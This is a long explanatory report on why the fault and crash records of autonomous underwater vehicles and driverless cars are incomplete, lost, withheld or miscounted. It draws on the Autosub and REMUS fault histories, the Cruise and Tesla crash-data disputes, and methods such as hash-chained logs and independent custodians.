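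Other indicators change too much after a single omission. Nine missions in 15 weeks is two or three a month. If the team skips the hazard discussion before one of three missions in a month, R1 drops from 100 to 67 percent. Thieme and Utne's general example of a threshold scale treats anything up to 75 percent as critical, so that one omission would move the indicator from the best class to the worst. Thieme and Utne recognise that such percentages depend heavily on the number of missions, and that season and weather can bias them. They also doubt that the whole system is worth the effort for an organisation with a single REMUS.

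### Water in the hull

Leaks show why people have to inspect the vehicle as well as check its log. ISO's *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2026), an international standard on AUV risk and reliability, states that current technology can't recognise a structural fault directly while the vehicle is operating. The vehicle detects leaks only indirectly, through sensor readings such as pressure or moisture. If the water doesn't reach a working sensor, a leaking vehicle's fault log will look the same as a dry one's.

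Ingrid describes such a case in *Leak observed but not detected by leak sensors*, a post on a forum for users of Blue Robotics' underwater equipment. During a dive, the computer lost its connection to a remotely operated vehicle, which a pilot steers through a cable. When the crew brought the vehicle up and opened it to look for the problem, they noticed small streaks of droplets in the electronics housing, but they had received no leak warning.

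Another user suggested that the water might not have reached the sensor yet, the probes might have come out of their absorbent foam tips, or somebody might have configured the warning wrongly. Ingrid thought the leak had probably been too small to reach the sensor, or that the lost connection had blocked the warning. The crew found the water only because an unrelated problem made them open the housing.

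Droplets inside a hull don't prove that it leaked. If the crew seals the hull on deck in air at 20 °C and 60 percent relative humidity, moisture will condense on any inside surface that cold water later chills below about 12 °C. "Water in hull" is therefore a poor maintenance entry. A useful one would give the amount of water, where it was, whether it was salty, which seals the crew had last opened, and whether the leak sensor responded when somebody wetted it. For O3, somebody then has to compare the entry with the fault log.

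The timing of inspections also matters, because an inspection that finds water shows only that it got in since the previous inspection. If the crew opens the hull after every fifth mission, nobody can tell during which of the five missions the leak occurred, or whether the vehicle finished several missions with water inside.

A more sensitive sensor could put part of this evidence in the log. *An Open Toolkit for Underwater Field Robotics* (2025) describes a leak detector that uses a very cheap humidity sensor. When the developers put a drop of water into a sealed canister, the relative humidity began to rise after about a minute and climbed from 63 to 80 percent over roughly 20 minutes. If an AUV logged these readings, an analyst could estimate when the water got in. But relative humidity also rises when a sealed hull cools, so the software would have to correct for temperature or it might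 report a leak on every cold dive. Somebody would still have to open the hull to find which seal had failed.

### What people notice and instruments don't

Some manual entries explain readings that would otherwise be puzzling. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, reproduces part of the crew's report on Sentry's 510th dive. Sentry wandered off its survey lines whenever it went faster than 0.6 metres per second. The crew attributed this to strong, uneven drag from a methane sensor they had attached to the recovery hook, and they decided to keep to that speed on the following surveys. The vehicle's logs would contain the wandering track and the thrusters' corrections, but not the fact that a bulky instrument was hanging off one side.

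Tests of self-driving cars rely on people for a similar reason. Safety drivers usually have to log failures of the automation even when they don't need to take over, according to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing such data with the public. Its examples include a car that misjudges its own position and a car that detects an object that isn't there. The perception software can't log a phantom object as a fault because it processes the object as real, so a person has to check the car's surroundings.

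Driverless trucks have nobody on board to record events by hand. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studies incidents with the autonomous haul trucks that Volvo operates at customer sites. An investigation usually begins with a ticket, a short report that typically describes a visible symptom, such as a truck that stopped unexpectedly. Experienced operators sometimes notice problems that are not obvious in the logs. The ticket may also be the only source of information on anything the truck did not record, such as what another vehicle was doing.

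### Late entries and wrong theories

The time on a ticket can be several minutes after the fault began, because people often write tickets in the field once the truck has stopped. Seegers and colleagues need the time of the fault to within a few seconds to analyse the logs automatically. A truck travelling at 30 km/h covers 2.5 kilometres in five minutes, so an engineer who trusts the ticket may study the wrong stretch of road and mistake a harmless warning there for the cause.

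Seegers and colleagues start from the reported time and search the log for the last moment when the system was working normally and for the first error. This works well if the fault left a clear trace, but the search can miss a message that never arrived or a faulty value that stayed within its normal range. In those cases, the operator's rough estimate of the time may be the best clue available.

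Tickets also mix what people saw with what they think happened. Six of the 12 tickets in the study contained a theory about the cause. In one case a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and the reporter, who had seen it briefly exceed its speed limit, blamed the speed control. The defect was in the part of the software that looks for impassable terrain, so the reporter's theory would have led an engineer to search in the wrong place. But the overspeed was real, and an engineer who dismissed the ticket would have missed a fact essential to explaining the incident.

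A form with separate boxes for observations and suspected causes would help. Seegers and colleagues have an AI model separate the two before their diagnostic software looks for the cause, but they warn that the model could mistake a theory for an observation if it is phrased like one. For example, a reporter's theory that "the speed control overshot" reads like something the reporter saw.

### Missing and misleading entries

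*Plant Memory* (2026), a paper on industrial maintenance, reports that a typical maintenance system records which parts technicians used and what they cost, but rarely why the equipment failed or what fixed it. When the reason is recorded, it may be in a remark such as "grease nahi tha, brg jam", a mixture of Hindi and English meaning that there was no grease and the bearing jammed. A search for "lubrication" wouldn't find that remark.

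*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent check on such records. It used an AI language model to sort 16,316 maintenance records from 280 turbines, covering about nine years. In 1,251 of the records, nobody had entered a code for the turbine part concerned. The model could confidently supply the missing code for only 40 percent of these, because the accompanying text was often very short.

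The type of maintenance was a bigger problem. The archive contained only work that technicians had filed as corrective, for repairs, or predictive, for things they expected to fail. The model reclassified 24.5 percent of the records, mostly from corrective work to servicing, inspections or resets. Counting every corrective entry as a failure would therefore have included some routine servicing.

That figure is probably too high. One of the researchers checked 800 records against the original text and accepted only 65 percent of the model's changes from one named type to another. Even so, a failure rate based on the original labels could be far from the true rate, and the turbines' owners couldn't tell from the labels alone.

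The model classified 21 percent of the records as having too little information to identify how the equipment had failed. Technicians had written things like "work completed" or "see details", with no details attached. The model seems to have used this category too often. In the sample, the researcher agreed with it in only 79 of 169 such cases. In the other 90, the text either supported some description of the problem or showed that there had been no failure.

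The model also made the opposite mistake. In one record, an alarm and an improvement after a replacement were good evidence of a defective generator bearing, but the model also named a particular kind of metal fatigue. An invented detail like this is more dangerous than a blank field, because the next reader will think a technician saw it.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

Even when a report is full and accurate, readers can count failures differently. Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models classify the crew's written accounts of Sentry dives. The models fully agreed on 264 of 387 classifications, or 68 percent, and the researchers settled the rest. When the models disagreed about whether a dive had failed, one counted it as a failure because something went wrong, and the other counted it as a success because Sentry still achieved its goals.

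Both definitions are reasonable, but they give very different results. Of the 445 dives, 192 (43 percent) departed from the plan in some way, but the crew aborted only 24 (5 percent). The wider definition includes bad weather and running out of time as well as broken equipment. It also depends on how much the crew chose to mention. The 253 dives without an issue are those for which nobody reported one, and a tired crew at the end of a long cruise may leave out a small problem that they would have described in the first week.

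People who keep manual records may also have reasons to leave things out. Thieme and Utne consider O3 only partly robust against manipulation, because it depends on properly kept maintenance logs. The technician responsible for recording water in the hull may have fitted the seal, and so have a reason not to report a leak. Someone can also improve EW1 by recording an inspection that never took place.

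An accidental omission affects an outcome indicator in the same way as a deliberate one. If nobody records the water, O3 stays at zero and the vehicle looks safer. A crew that starts keeping better notes will therefore appear to have more problems than before, and more than a careless crew with an identical vehicle. If a manager rewards low numbers, the records will probably get worse.

### Software that helps to fill the gaps

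Thieme and Utne wanted computers to collect as much data as possible, since manual collection takes the crew away from other work. They advise designers to plan for this before building the vehicle, because the necessary interfaces are harder to add later. EW4, the percentage of expected status messages received, is a good candidate for automatic collection because software can calculate it using only the message schedule and a list of the messages that arrived.

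Language models have since made it much cheaper to process records people have already written. Malyi and colleagues' model processed nine years of notes in under seven hours, for about $369. They present it as a way to find and sort records for an engineer to check, and their results support that use. The model can correct a wrong label when the text contains the evidence, but it can't recover an observation that nobody wrote down.

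Software could also draft the record while the crew still remembers the dive. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), of NATO's maritime research centre, propose that language models combine logs, alarms and operators' notes into short chronologies for people to review. They expect this to speed up fault diagnosis, but report no trial. They also warn that current models have difficulty with causes and the order of events, especially when the entries come from several components and some are missing.

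The system in *Plant Memory* is more modest and may suit small crews better. It checks the maintenance records for gaps and generates questions for the technicians. After the aborted mission at NTNU, software of this kind could have prompted the crew that same evening to record what they had found in the thruster.

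## Lost, overwritten and withheld records

Prompting a crew to write things down helps only if the record then survives and reaches the people who need it. It can go missing or become unreliable in several ways, which leave different traces:

| What happened | Example | What may reveal it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The system never detected the event | A speed sensor that reads 10 percent low | A second instrument or an inspection |
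| Nothing and nobody wrote it down | A signal missing from the logging list | The logging settings, if someone kept them |
| Newer data overwrote it | A full memory card that drops its oldest files | A gap in the file numbers or dates |
| The vehicle never transmitted it | An AUV out of acoustic range | The vehicle's own copy, after recovery |
| It disappeared with the vehicle | An AUV lost under ice | The loss itself |
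| Someone holds it and doesn't share it | Crash data on a manufacturer's server | Upload receipts, file names and server logs |
| Someone altered it | An entry edited after a crash | A mismatch with a checksum or another copy |

If an event is missing from the log, the system may have failed to detect it, or detected it but not recorded it. To tell which, an analyst needs the software settings for that day, which show whether the system tested for the fault and had a place to record the result. Outsiders can't easily tell overwritten records from withheld ones, because in both cases the operator replies that it doesn't have the data. A checksum can show that a file has changed, but not whether a person or a failing memory chip changed it.

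Some records are missing because a company had not yet begun to keep them. A Tesla engineer testified that the company did not maintain crash records for its driver-assistance system until March 2018 (Burnett, 2025, *Tesla did not keep early Autopilot crash data, engineer admits*). A crash count based on those records would jump in 2018 even if crashes had not become more frequent. Manufacturers also have no records of crashes they never learned about.

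### Two vehicles lost under Antarctic ice

The British AUV Autosub2 completed its first mission beneath the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf, on 13 February 2005. Three days later it set out on a second mission and did not return. Griffiths and Trembanis report in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* that it stopped beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the seaward edge.

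The mission log was on board Autosub2, so investigators had to rely on the signals the ship had received. Before setting off, the vehicle circled near the ship and reported normal readings for depth, speed, battery voltage and the leak sensor. One fin angle was a little high, but it had come down when the crew checked again. At 07:48 the vehicle acknowledged the command to start. Its emergency beacon then sounded every ten minutes, as it should. At 08:28 the crew pulled in the listening equipment so the ship could do other work.

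When the ship returned about six hours after the start, the vehicle's beacon was sounding once a minute, which meant that the beacon had dropped out on its cable, as it does when a mission aborts. The crew measured the range from three positions and placed the vehicle 17.5 kilometres from its starting point and within 200 metres of its planned track, where it remained five days later. It had probably been on course when it stopped, and at its last reported speed of 1.25 metres per second it would have taken just under four hours to get there.

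If the ship had stayed in range and kept listening, the change in the beacon's rhythm would have dated the failure to within about ten minutes. It would not have revealed the cause, because an abort command, a loss of power to the release circuit or, less plausibly, a violent shock would each have released the beacon.

The board of inquiry reached the limit of this evidence. According to Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, it concluded that a technical failure of the vehicle had caused the loss, but it could not identify the actual cause without examining the vehicle. It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It also estimated where the underlying fault had come from:

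- manufacturing or assembly, 52 percent
- maintenance, 25 percent
- design, 14 percent
- operations, 7 percent
- external factors, 1 percent.

These percentages are judgements, which Griffiths and Trembanis explain were reached by having experts meet and agree on one group answer, a method open to groupthink. Even if the figures are right, there was nearly an even chance that the fault arose somewhere other than manufacturing or assembly. The percentages are still useful for deciding what to improve, and Strutt recommends particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring. The board didn't need the missing log for its main criticism of management, because it could establish on land that the design team had no formal procedures for assessing reliability or technical risk.

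The beacon gave the team the vehicle's precise position, but they could not reach it. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* expresses some hope that the ice will one day break off, melt and release the vehicle. Lost AUVs do sometimes turn up. Griffiths and Trembanis mention a REMUS 100 that was found essentially intact after being missing for ten months.

The loss of Ran, an AUV that belonged to the University of Gothenburg, left even less evidence than that of Autosub2. Ran failed to reach its meeting point after a dive under the Dotson Ice Shelf in early 2024. Searches with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones found nothing, according to ITGC, an international research programme on the nearby Thwaites Glacier. Autosub2's investigators at least knew where the vehicle was and that its beacon had dropped.

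The National's *New era for Antarctic exploration as robot sub dives beneath ice shelf* (2024) reports two theories from the scientists about how Ran was lost. The ice may have changed since an earlier dive, so that the programmed route led Ran into danger, or curious seals may have surrounded the vehicle and sent it into an emergency mode from which it never found its way back. The crew had seen more seals than usual, which makes the second theory possible but is very weak evidence for it. The distinction matters for Ran's replacement, expected in the winter of 2026/2027 according to University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, because a fresh survey of the ice before each dive would address only the first theory.

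### What Cruise showed its regulators

In the next case, the vehicle's records survived in full. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, and the taxi then moved towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

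The dispute was about what Cruise told and showed the authorities the next day. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. According to the report's timeline, within minutes of the crash Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the impact but not the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the street, and the pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was available from 2:14 a.m., but the system notified staff only once it had processed all the car's other data, at 6:28 a.m. An engineer had already worked out from other technical data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

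More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise says it meant to disclose the dragging by playing the full video and letting the officials ask questions. Its staff did not bring up the dragging in their first meetings with state and federal regulators, and poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly and in full. Cruise points out that it sent the full video to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, the same day. It also points out that it showed the video to the city's police, fire and transport agencies without technical trouble and discussed the dragging with them.

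California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintained that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review could not determine conclusively which video the DMV had seen, and the firm had not interviewed any regulators. The incident database also couldn't show which employees had opened the photographs. Unlike a file transfer, which leaves a copy that both sides can check, a video call leaves no dependable record of what the other person saw on screen.

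The written reports are clearer evidence. NHTSA's one-day report form required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left out the dragging and did not correct the omission in its ten-day report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office). In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (Transport Topics).

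Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. When Cruise announced the report, it applied that conclusion to the oral briefings of 3 October. The criminal charge concerned a written document, so the conclusion does not necessarily contradict it. The law firm's independence was limited. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm's clients included GM, and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM.

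### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He looked away to pick up a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

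In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui traced what happened to the car's data. Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot" that included what its cameras had detected. Once the server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. Data marked this way usually stays in place until the computer needs the space, so the snapshot was still on the car's Autopilot computer, though an ordinary search would not find it.

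Two months later a police investigator took the computer to a Tesla service centre. The technician told him the data were corrupted and later attested that he had never switched the Autopilot computer on. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. Switching it on could have started a software update that overwrote the snapshot.

For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs retrieved the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker working from an exact copy of the computer's memory found the snapshot data and confirmation that the server had received it. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts but openly takes the plaintiffs' side, adds that the memory contained the file's name, checksum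 and server location. These details let the plaintiffs demand Tesla's server logs, and Tesla produced the file.

It is less clear what had happened to the server copy in the meantime. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken deliberate action to delete it, but Electrek reports that the file Tesla produced had been on the server since the night of the crash. Tesla says it finds such files by searching an index for the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). In any such system, a search can miss a file that is on the server but not in the index.

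Tesla denies any cover-up. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Post that the company had been "clumsy", and told the jury that it would never have thought of hiding data that helped its case. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. It also argued that the handling of the data after the crash had no bearing on whether the car was defective, and that the accusations had inflamed the jury.

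The motion also states that the court found no cover-up. That is a slight overstatement, at least judging by the order the Post quotes, in which Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla's initial failure to produce the data was intentional. She still made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla was then expected to appeal (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)).

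Both sides found support in the recovered data, which showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The plaintiffs emphasised that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, and its motion lists an audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, one of them because McGee's foot was on the accelerator. Without the snapshot, the jury would have had much less evidence for choosing between these accounts.

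### How missing logs distort an estimate

A missing record can leave a crash unexplained, and many missing records can also distort estimates for a whole fleet. Suppose an AUV has carried out 100 missions, the logs of ten are missing, and four of the other 90 logs contain a fault. The share of surviving logs with a fault is 4.4 percent, but that is the share for all 100 missions only if faults were as common in the missing logs as in the rest.

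If none of the ten missing missions had a fault, the true share is 4 in 100. If all ten did, it is 14 in 100. The logs alone therefore show only that between 4 and 14 percent of the missions had a fault. In general, for *N* missions, *m* missing logs and *k* logs with a fault, the bounds are

*k*/*N* and (*k* + *m*)/*N*.

The distance between the bounds is *m*/*N*, the share of logs that are missing. Collecting more data narrows the range only if that share falls. A fleet with 1,000 missions, 100 missing logs and faults in 40 of the others has the same bounds of 4 and 14 percent.

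If the worst faults also destroy the logs, the true figure is likely to be above 4.4 percent, and an estimate from recovered logs is least reliable for those faults. Water that gets into the electronics may ruin the memory, and the log of a vehicle that fails under ice stays there with it. Suppose ten of the 100 missions had a fault and only four of their logs survived, along with 86 of the 90 logs from missions without a fault. The analyst again sees four faults in 90 logs and gets 4.4 percent, less than half the true 10 percent.

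Missing logs can also inflate the share of faults, as when a crew keeps every log from a troubled mission but deletes uneventful ones to free up space. If all ten missing logs were uneventful, the true figure is 4 percent.

Other evidence can tighten the bounds. Suppose the team only wants to count faults that disturbed a mission. Its notes show that six of the ten missing missions went to plan and that the crew later damaged the memory card. In a seventh, the vehicle failed and sank. Nothing is known about the other three. The lower bound is now 5 percent and the upper bound 8 percent. If the notes are right, the team can now show that it stayed below a limit of 10 percent. It couldn't before, because seven disturbed missions among the missing ten would have exceeded that limit. The notes help less if the team wants to count every fault, since a brief sensor timeout may have left no trace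 outside the log.

### Ways to protect the record

Sending data during the mission is the most direct protection against losing them with the vehicle. The most useful facts take little capacity to send. If Autosub2's beacon had used one rhythm after an abort command and another after a loss of power, the board could have told its two leading explanations apart, although it would still have had to find the cause of the abort or power failure. Cars can send far more, and Tesla's snapshot reached the server before the police reached the scene. But the car then marked its own copy for deletion, so Tesla, which had a stake in the outcome, held the only readily accessible copy. A car that kept its copy until an investigator released it would avoid this, but would need some extra storage.

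Crash-resistant storage protects data against impact, water and fire, but it doesn't help if nobody can reach the vehicle. Autosub2's memory may well be intact under the ice. A recorder could detach and float to the surface in open water, but under an ice shelf the ice would block it.

Alteration needs a different remedy, and a common one uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from data and that changes completely if even one character changes. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, changing entry 500 means recalculating every entry after it. A company that controls the whole log could do that, so the vehicle should also send its latest hash to an outside body, say once a minute. Changing or removing an older entry would then cause a mismatch with the hash that body holds. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, half the size of one of Sentry's acoustic messages.

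A log protected in this way is tamper-evident, but it may still be false or incomplete, because a stuck sensor's false readings are hashed like any others and an event that nobody logged has no hash. A hash can show that a file existed, but it cannot force anyone to hand the file over. The checksum in the Tesla's memory happened to provide some of this evidence, although that was not its purpose. The method is also relevant to AI software agents that can edit their own records.

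To guard against withholding, someone other than the operator should hold a copy of the data. In both road cases, access depended heavily on luck and bargaining. The plaintiffs in Florida recovered the snapshot because the highway patrol had kept the computer for five years. In San Francisco, the police let Cruise take its car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video. A rule requiring operators to give a public investigator the full data from a serious crash within a day would have prevented most of the dispute over the DMV meeting. NHTSA's experience supports this, because its video call also failed at the crucial part but the agency had the whole video the same day.

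In California, police officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the DMV may then request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Until the DMV requests them, the company may still hold the only copy of these records.

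In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in general, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out why the robot acted as it did. Recording internal states would help in a case like Cruise's, where the question was why the software did not detect a person under the car. But a flight recorder is useful largely because an independent agency has the legal power to collect and read it. If only the manufacturer could decode a robot's black box, investigators would be as dependent on the manufacturer as the Florida police were on Tesla.

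Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping and sharing more data. Street video shows passers-by who never agreed to it, and crash video may show someone's injuries. Cruise's contractor believed he was told to bring in his phone, instead of posting his pictures to the usual company channel, to protect the pedestrian. The concern is legitimate, but it mainly justifies limiting who can see a record and for how long. An operator can give a custodian an encrypted copy that nobody opens unless there is a serious crash. If there is none, the custodian deletes the copy after a fixed period.

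Companies also worry that detailed logs would reveal how their software works and be used against them in lawsuits. Courts and regulators already protect trade secrets by giving investigators the full document and the public a redacted one, as Cruise did with the engineering firm Exponent's technical analysis of the crash. The fear of lawsuits is harder to address, because a company that expects its logs to count against it has a reason to record less. A legal minimum for what the vehicle must record limits how much a company can leave out. Complete logs can also clear a company, as Tesla says its snapshot should have done.

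Encryption protects privacy and trade secrets, but it can shut out independent investigators. The hacker who found the snapshot told the Post that Tesla has since tightened its controls and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. One way around this is to split the key among the manufacturer, the owner and a public investigator, so that any two of them can open the record. The manufacturer then could not read the deposited copy alone or stop the other two from reading it.

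## Counting logged faults and turning them into rates

An analyst with a complete set of logs still has to decide what to count. Fault coding means merging entries that describe the same fault, excluding messages that don't indicate a fault, and categorizing the remaining faults. The analyst then divides the number of faults by the exposure to get a rate.

Each of these decisions can change the result. Autosub3, the British AUV that succeeded Autosub2, covered 75 km on its mission 404 in the summer of 2006. Griffiths and Trembanis list seven faults for it:

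- Before launch, the crew could not load the emergency abort weight properly.
- Also before launch, they found a potential short circuit in the motor controller.
- The propeller lost speed, as it had on the two previous missions.
- The instrument that measures temperature and salinity dropped out for an hour.
- During recovery, the lifting lines caught on the rudder.
- A trapped line cost the vehicle one of its fins.
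- The vehicle hit the ship, which damaged an acoustic transducer.

The last three probably belong to one difficult recovery, and merging them leaves five faults. An analyst studying faults under water would also leave out the recovery and the two problems found on deck, which leaves two. If the slow propeller is the same unrepaired defect as before, only one fault is new. The fault count for the same 75 km can therefore be seven, five, two or one.

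The right figure depends on the purpose of the count. An analyst deciding what to repair should count the propeller defect once, however many missions it affected. To estimate how often missions run into trouble, the analyst should count it in each mission it affected, because the defect is a danger on every dive until it is repaired. The analyst needs to write down the counting rule before starting and apply it to every mission.

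### Dividing by exposure

The two most common measures are simple averages:

mean time between faults = total operating time / number of faults

mean distance between faults = total distance / number of faults

Neither formula uses the actual intervals between faults, so the result can be a poor forecast for any one mission. Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, counted 64 faults in the first 240 Autosub missions, which covered 2,994 km. That is one fault every 47 km. If faults occurred independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one on a 150 km mission would be

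1 − e^(−150/47) ≈ 96 percent.

A fitted curve that let the fault rate change with distance gave a chance of only 40 percent. The average is misleading here because some missions had several faults while most had none, and because the rate fell as a mission went on. Most faults happened around launch or recovery, so long missions did not have many more faults than short ones.

### Two REMUS vehicles

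Griffiths and colleagues (2009) published the fault history of two REMUS 100 vehicles, Boomerang I and Boomerang II, which California Polytechnic State University used mainly in coastal waters. The vehicles covered 4,031 km in 189 missions over nearly eight years. The team logged 507 faults of 37 kinds, an average of one every 1.28 hours or 7.95 km. Yet Griffiths and colleagues classed 173 missions (91.5 percent) as successful, and neither vehicle was lost.

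Seven recurring items account for much of the contrast. The explanations below draw on the log and on comments from an engineer at the manufacturer.

| Logged item | Entries | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck on surface, attempting to dive | 133 | Waves or buoyancy delayed the dive |
| Tilt self-test failed | 115 | The vehicle tilted while avoiding the bottom |
| Bioluminescence data out of date | 49 | A software error affecting a science instrument |
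| Depth sensor noisy | 42 | One misread value before the mission started |
| Emergency climb at low altitude | 41 | The vehicle came too close to the bottom or hit it |
| Ground fault | 36 | Most often a badly fitted plug |
| Salinity out of range | 36 | A bad conductivity reading |

According to the study's text, these items account for 467 of the 507 entries. Excluding them leaves 40 faults and raises the mean distance between faults to 101 km, so this coding decision changes the result more than twelvefold. However, their counts in the study's table add up to 452, which would leave 55 faults and a mean distance of 73 km. The study contains no explanation for the difference of 15.

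How log entries are coded affects the mean distance between faults more than chance does here. If the 40 faults occurred independently, a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean would run from about 74 to 141 km. That interval is wide, but counting every entry as a fault gives a mean of 8 km, far below it.

Leaving out all seven items would understate the vehicles' fault rate. A ground fault can mean seawater in a circuit, and some of the emergency climbs followed a collision with the seabed. Leaving out the tilt failures is easier to justify. When a REMUS gets too close to the seabed, it pitches up and stops its propeller, which takes its tilt outside the normal limits and makes it fail the self-test. The same approach to the seabed may also produce an emergency-climb entry, so counting both entries could count one event twice.

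A safety analyst might reasonably count the ground faults and emergency climbs and leave out the other five items. That leaves 132 faults in the table, or one every 31 km. This rate is probably the most useful of these figures for judging danger to the vehicle, though someone concerned with the quality of the scientific data would also want to count the salinity and bioluminescence warnings.

Repeated messages may inflate the total further. According to the study, the bioluminescence warning appeared on mission 1 and recurred on 14 more missions, but the table lists 49 entries for it. If both figures are right, the vehicles logged the warning more than three times per affected mission on average, and counting it once per mission would reduce the 49 entries to 15.

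Even a careful count gives every fault the same weight. On one mission, a seal on an added sensor failed and the hull filled with water. The vehicle kept moving only because its propeller was turning fast enough, and it sank beside the pier when it arrived. That failure adds one to the total, and so does a wave that delays a dive by ten seconds. Experts have to judge how likely each fault is to end in a loss.

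Aborted missions are another possible unit to count. On 28 missions the vehicle aborted without the operators calling for it, or one such mission every 144 km. Only 16 missions failed, so at least 12 of these 28 still counted as successes. Aborts are easier to recognise than faults, but counting aborts misses any dangerous fault that the vehicle failed to respond to.

The choice of exposure also affects how the two vehicles compare. Boomerang I had 23 percent more faults per mission than Boomerang II, 34 percent more per kilometre and 48 percent more per hour. These figures use the same fault counts but differ because Boomerang I's missions were shorter on average and it covered more distance per hour.

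### Autosub2 and Autosub3

The choice of exposure matters even more when the missions themselves change. Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, compared the vehicle with its predecessor:

| | Autosub2 | Autosub3 |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 216 | 42 |
| Distance travelled | 2,125 km | 2,184 km |
| Average mission length | 9.8 km | 52 km |
| Logged faults | 50 | 67 |
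| Faults per mission | 0.23 | 1.60 |
| Faults per km | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Mean time between faults | 7 hours | 5.4 hours |

Autosub3 had almost seven times as many faults per mission, but its missions were more than five times as long, so its fault rate per kilometre was about 30 percent higher. If both vehicles had the same underlying rate and faults occurred independently, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The table is therefore weak evidence that Autosub3 was less reliable over a given distance.

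Brito and Griffiths are not surprised by the increase, because most of Autosub3's campaigns were meant to improve its reliability and test it severely. That is plausible, but many of the earlier missions were trials too. The figures in the Autosub2 column are identical to those for the first 216 missions in the original Autosub study. Of these missions, 55 were short runs in a dock and a harbour, averaging 620 metres and producing only two faults in total. In many of them, operators controlled the vehicle remotely. Excluding these runs raises the older vehicle's rate from 0.23 to 0.30 faults per mission and barely changes its rate per kilometre.

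The column label is also doubtful. The 216 missions took place between 1996 and 1999, and Griffiths and Trembanis attribute one of them, mission 186, to Autosub1. So the comparison may be with an earlier version of the vehicle than the table suggests.

The fault rate varied far more within the older vehicle's own record than between the two columns. Griffiths and colleagues divided its first 240 missions into six groups, whose rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.070 faults per kilometre, a fourteenfold difference. The group with the highest rate included the first campaign outside Britain. The lowest rate came later, after the team had repaired earlier faults, improved its checklists and introduced automated launch and recovery. The rate then rose in the sixth group, partly because a new system for deploying a recovery float had several problems.

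The people compiling the two lists may also have used different rules. Autosub3's list includes problems that the crew found before launch, damage during recovery, and a fault in a receiver on the ship rather than on the vehicle. It also lists the failing acoustic telemetry separately for several missions in a row. The original study took its faults from the mission log sheets and may not have counted all of these in the same way.

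Each category's share of the faults can mislead as well. Human error fell from 22 percent of the older vehicle's faults to 10 percent of Autosub3's, which Brito and Griffiths interpret as a gain in human reliability. The counts were 11 and about seven, and the percentage fell partly because mechanical problems rose from one entry to 20. Human errors per kilometre fell by more than a third, but errors per mission tripled. If people make most of their mistakes while preparing, launching and recovering the vehicle, the rate per mission is the better measure, and by that measure human reliability got worse.

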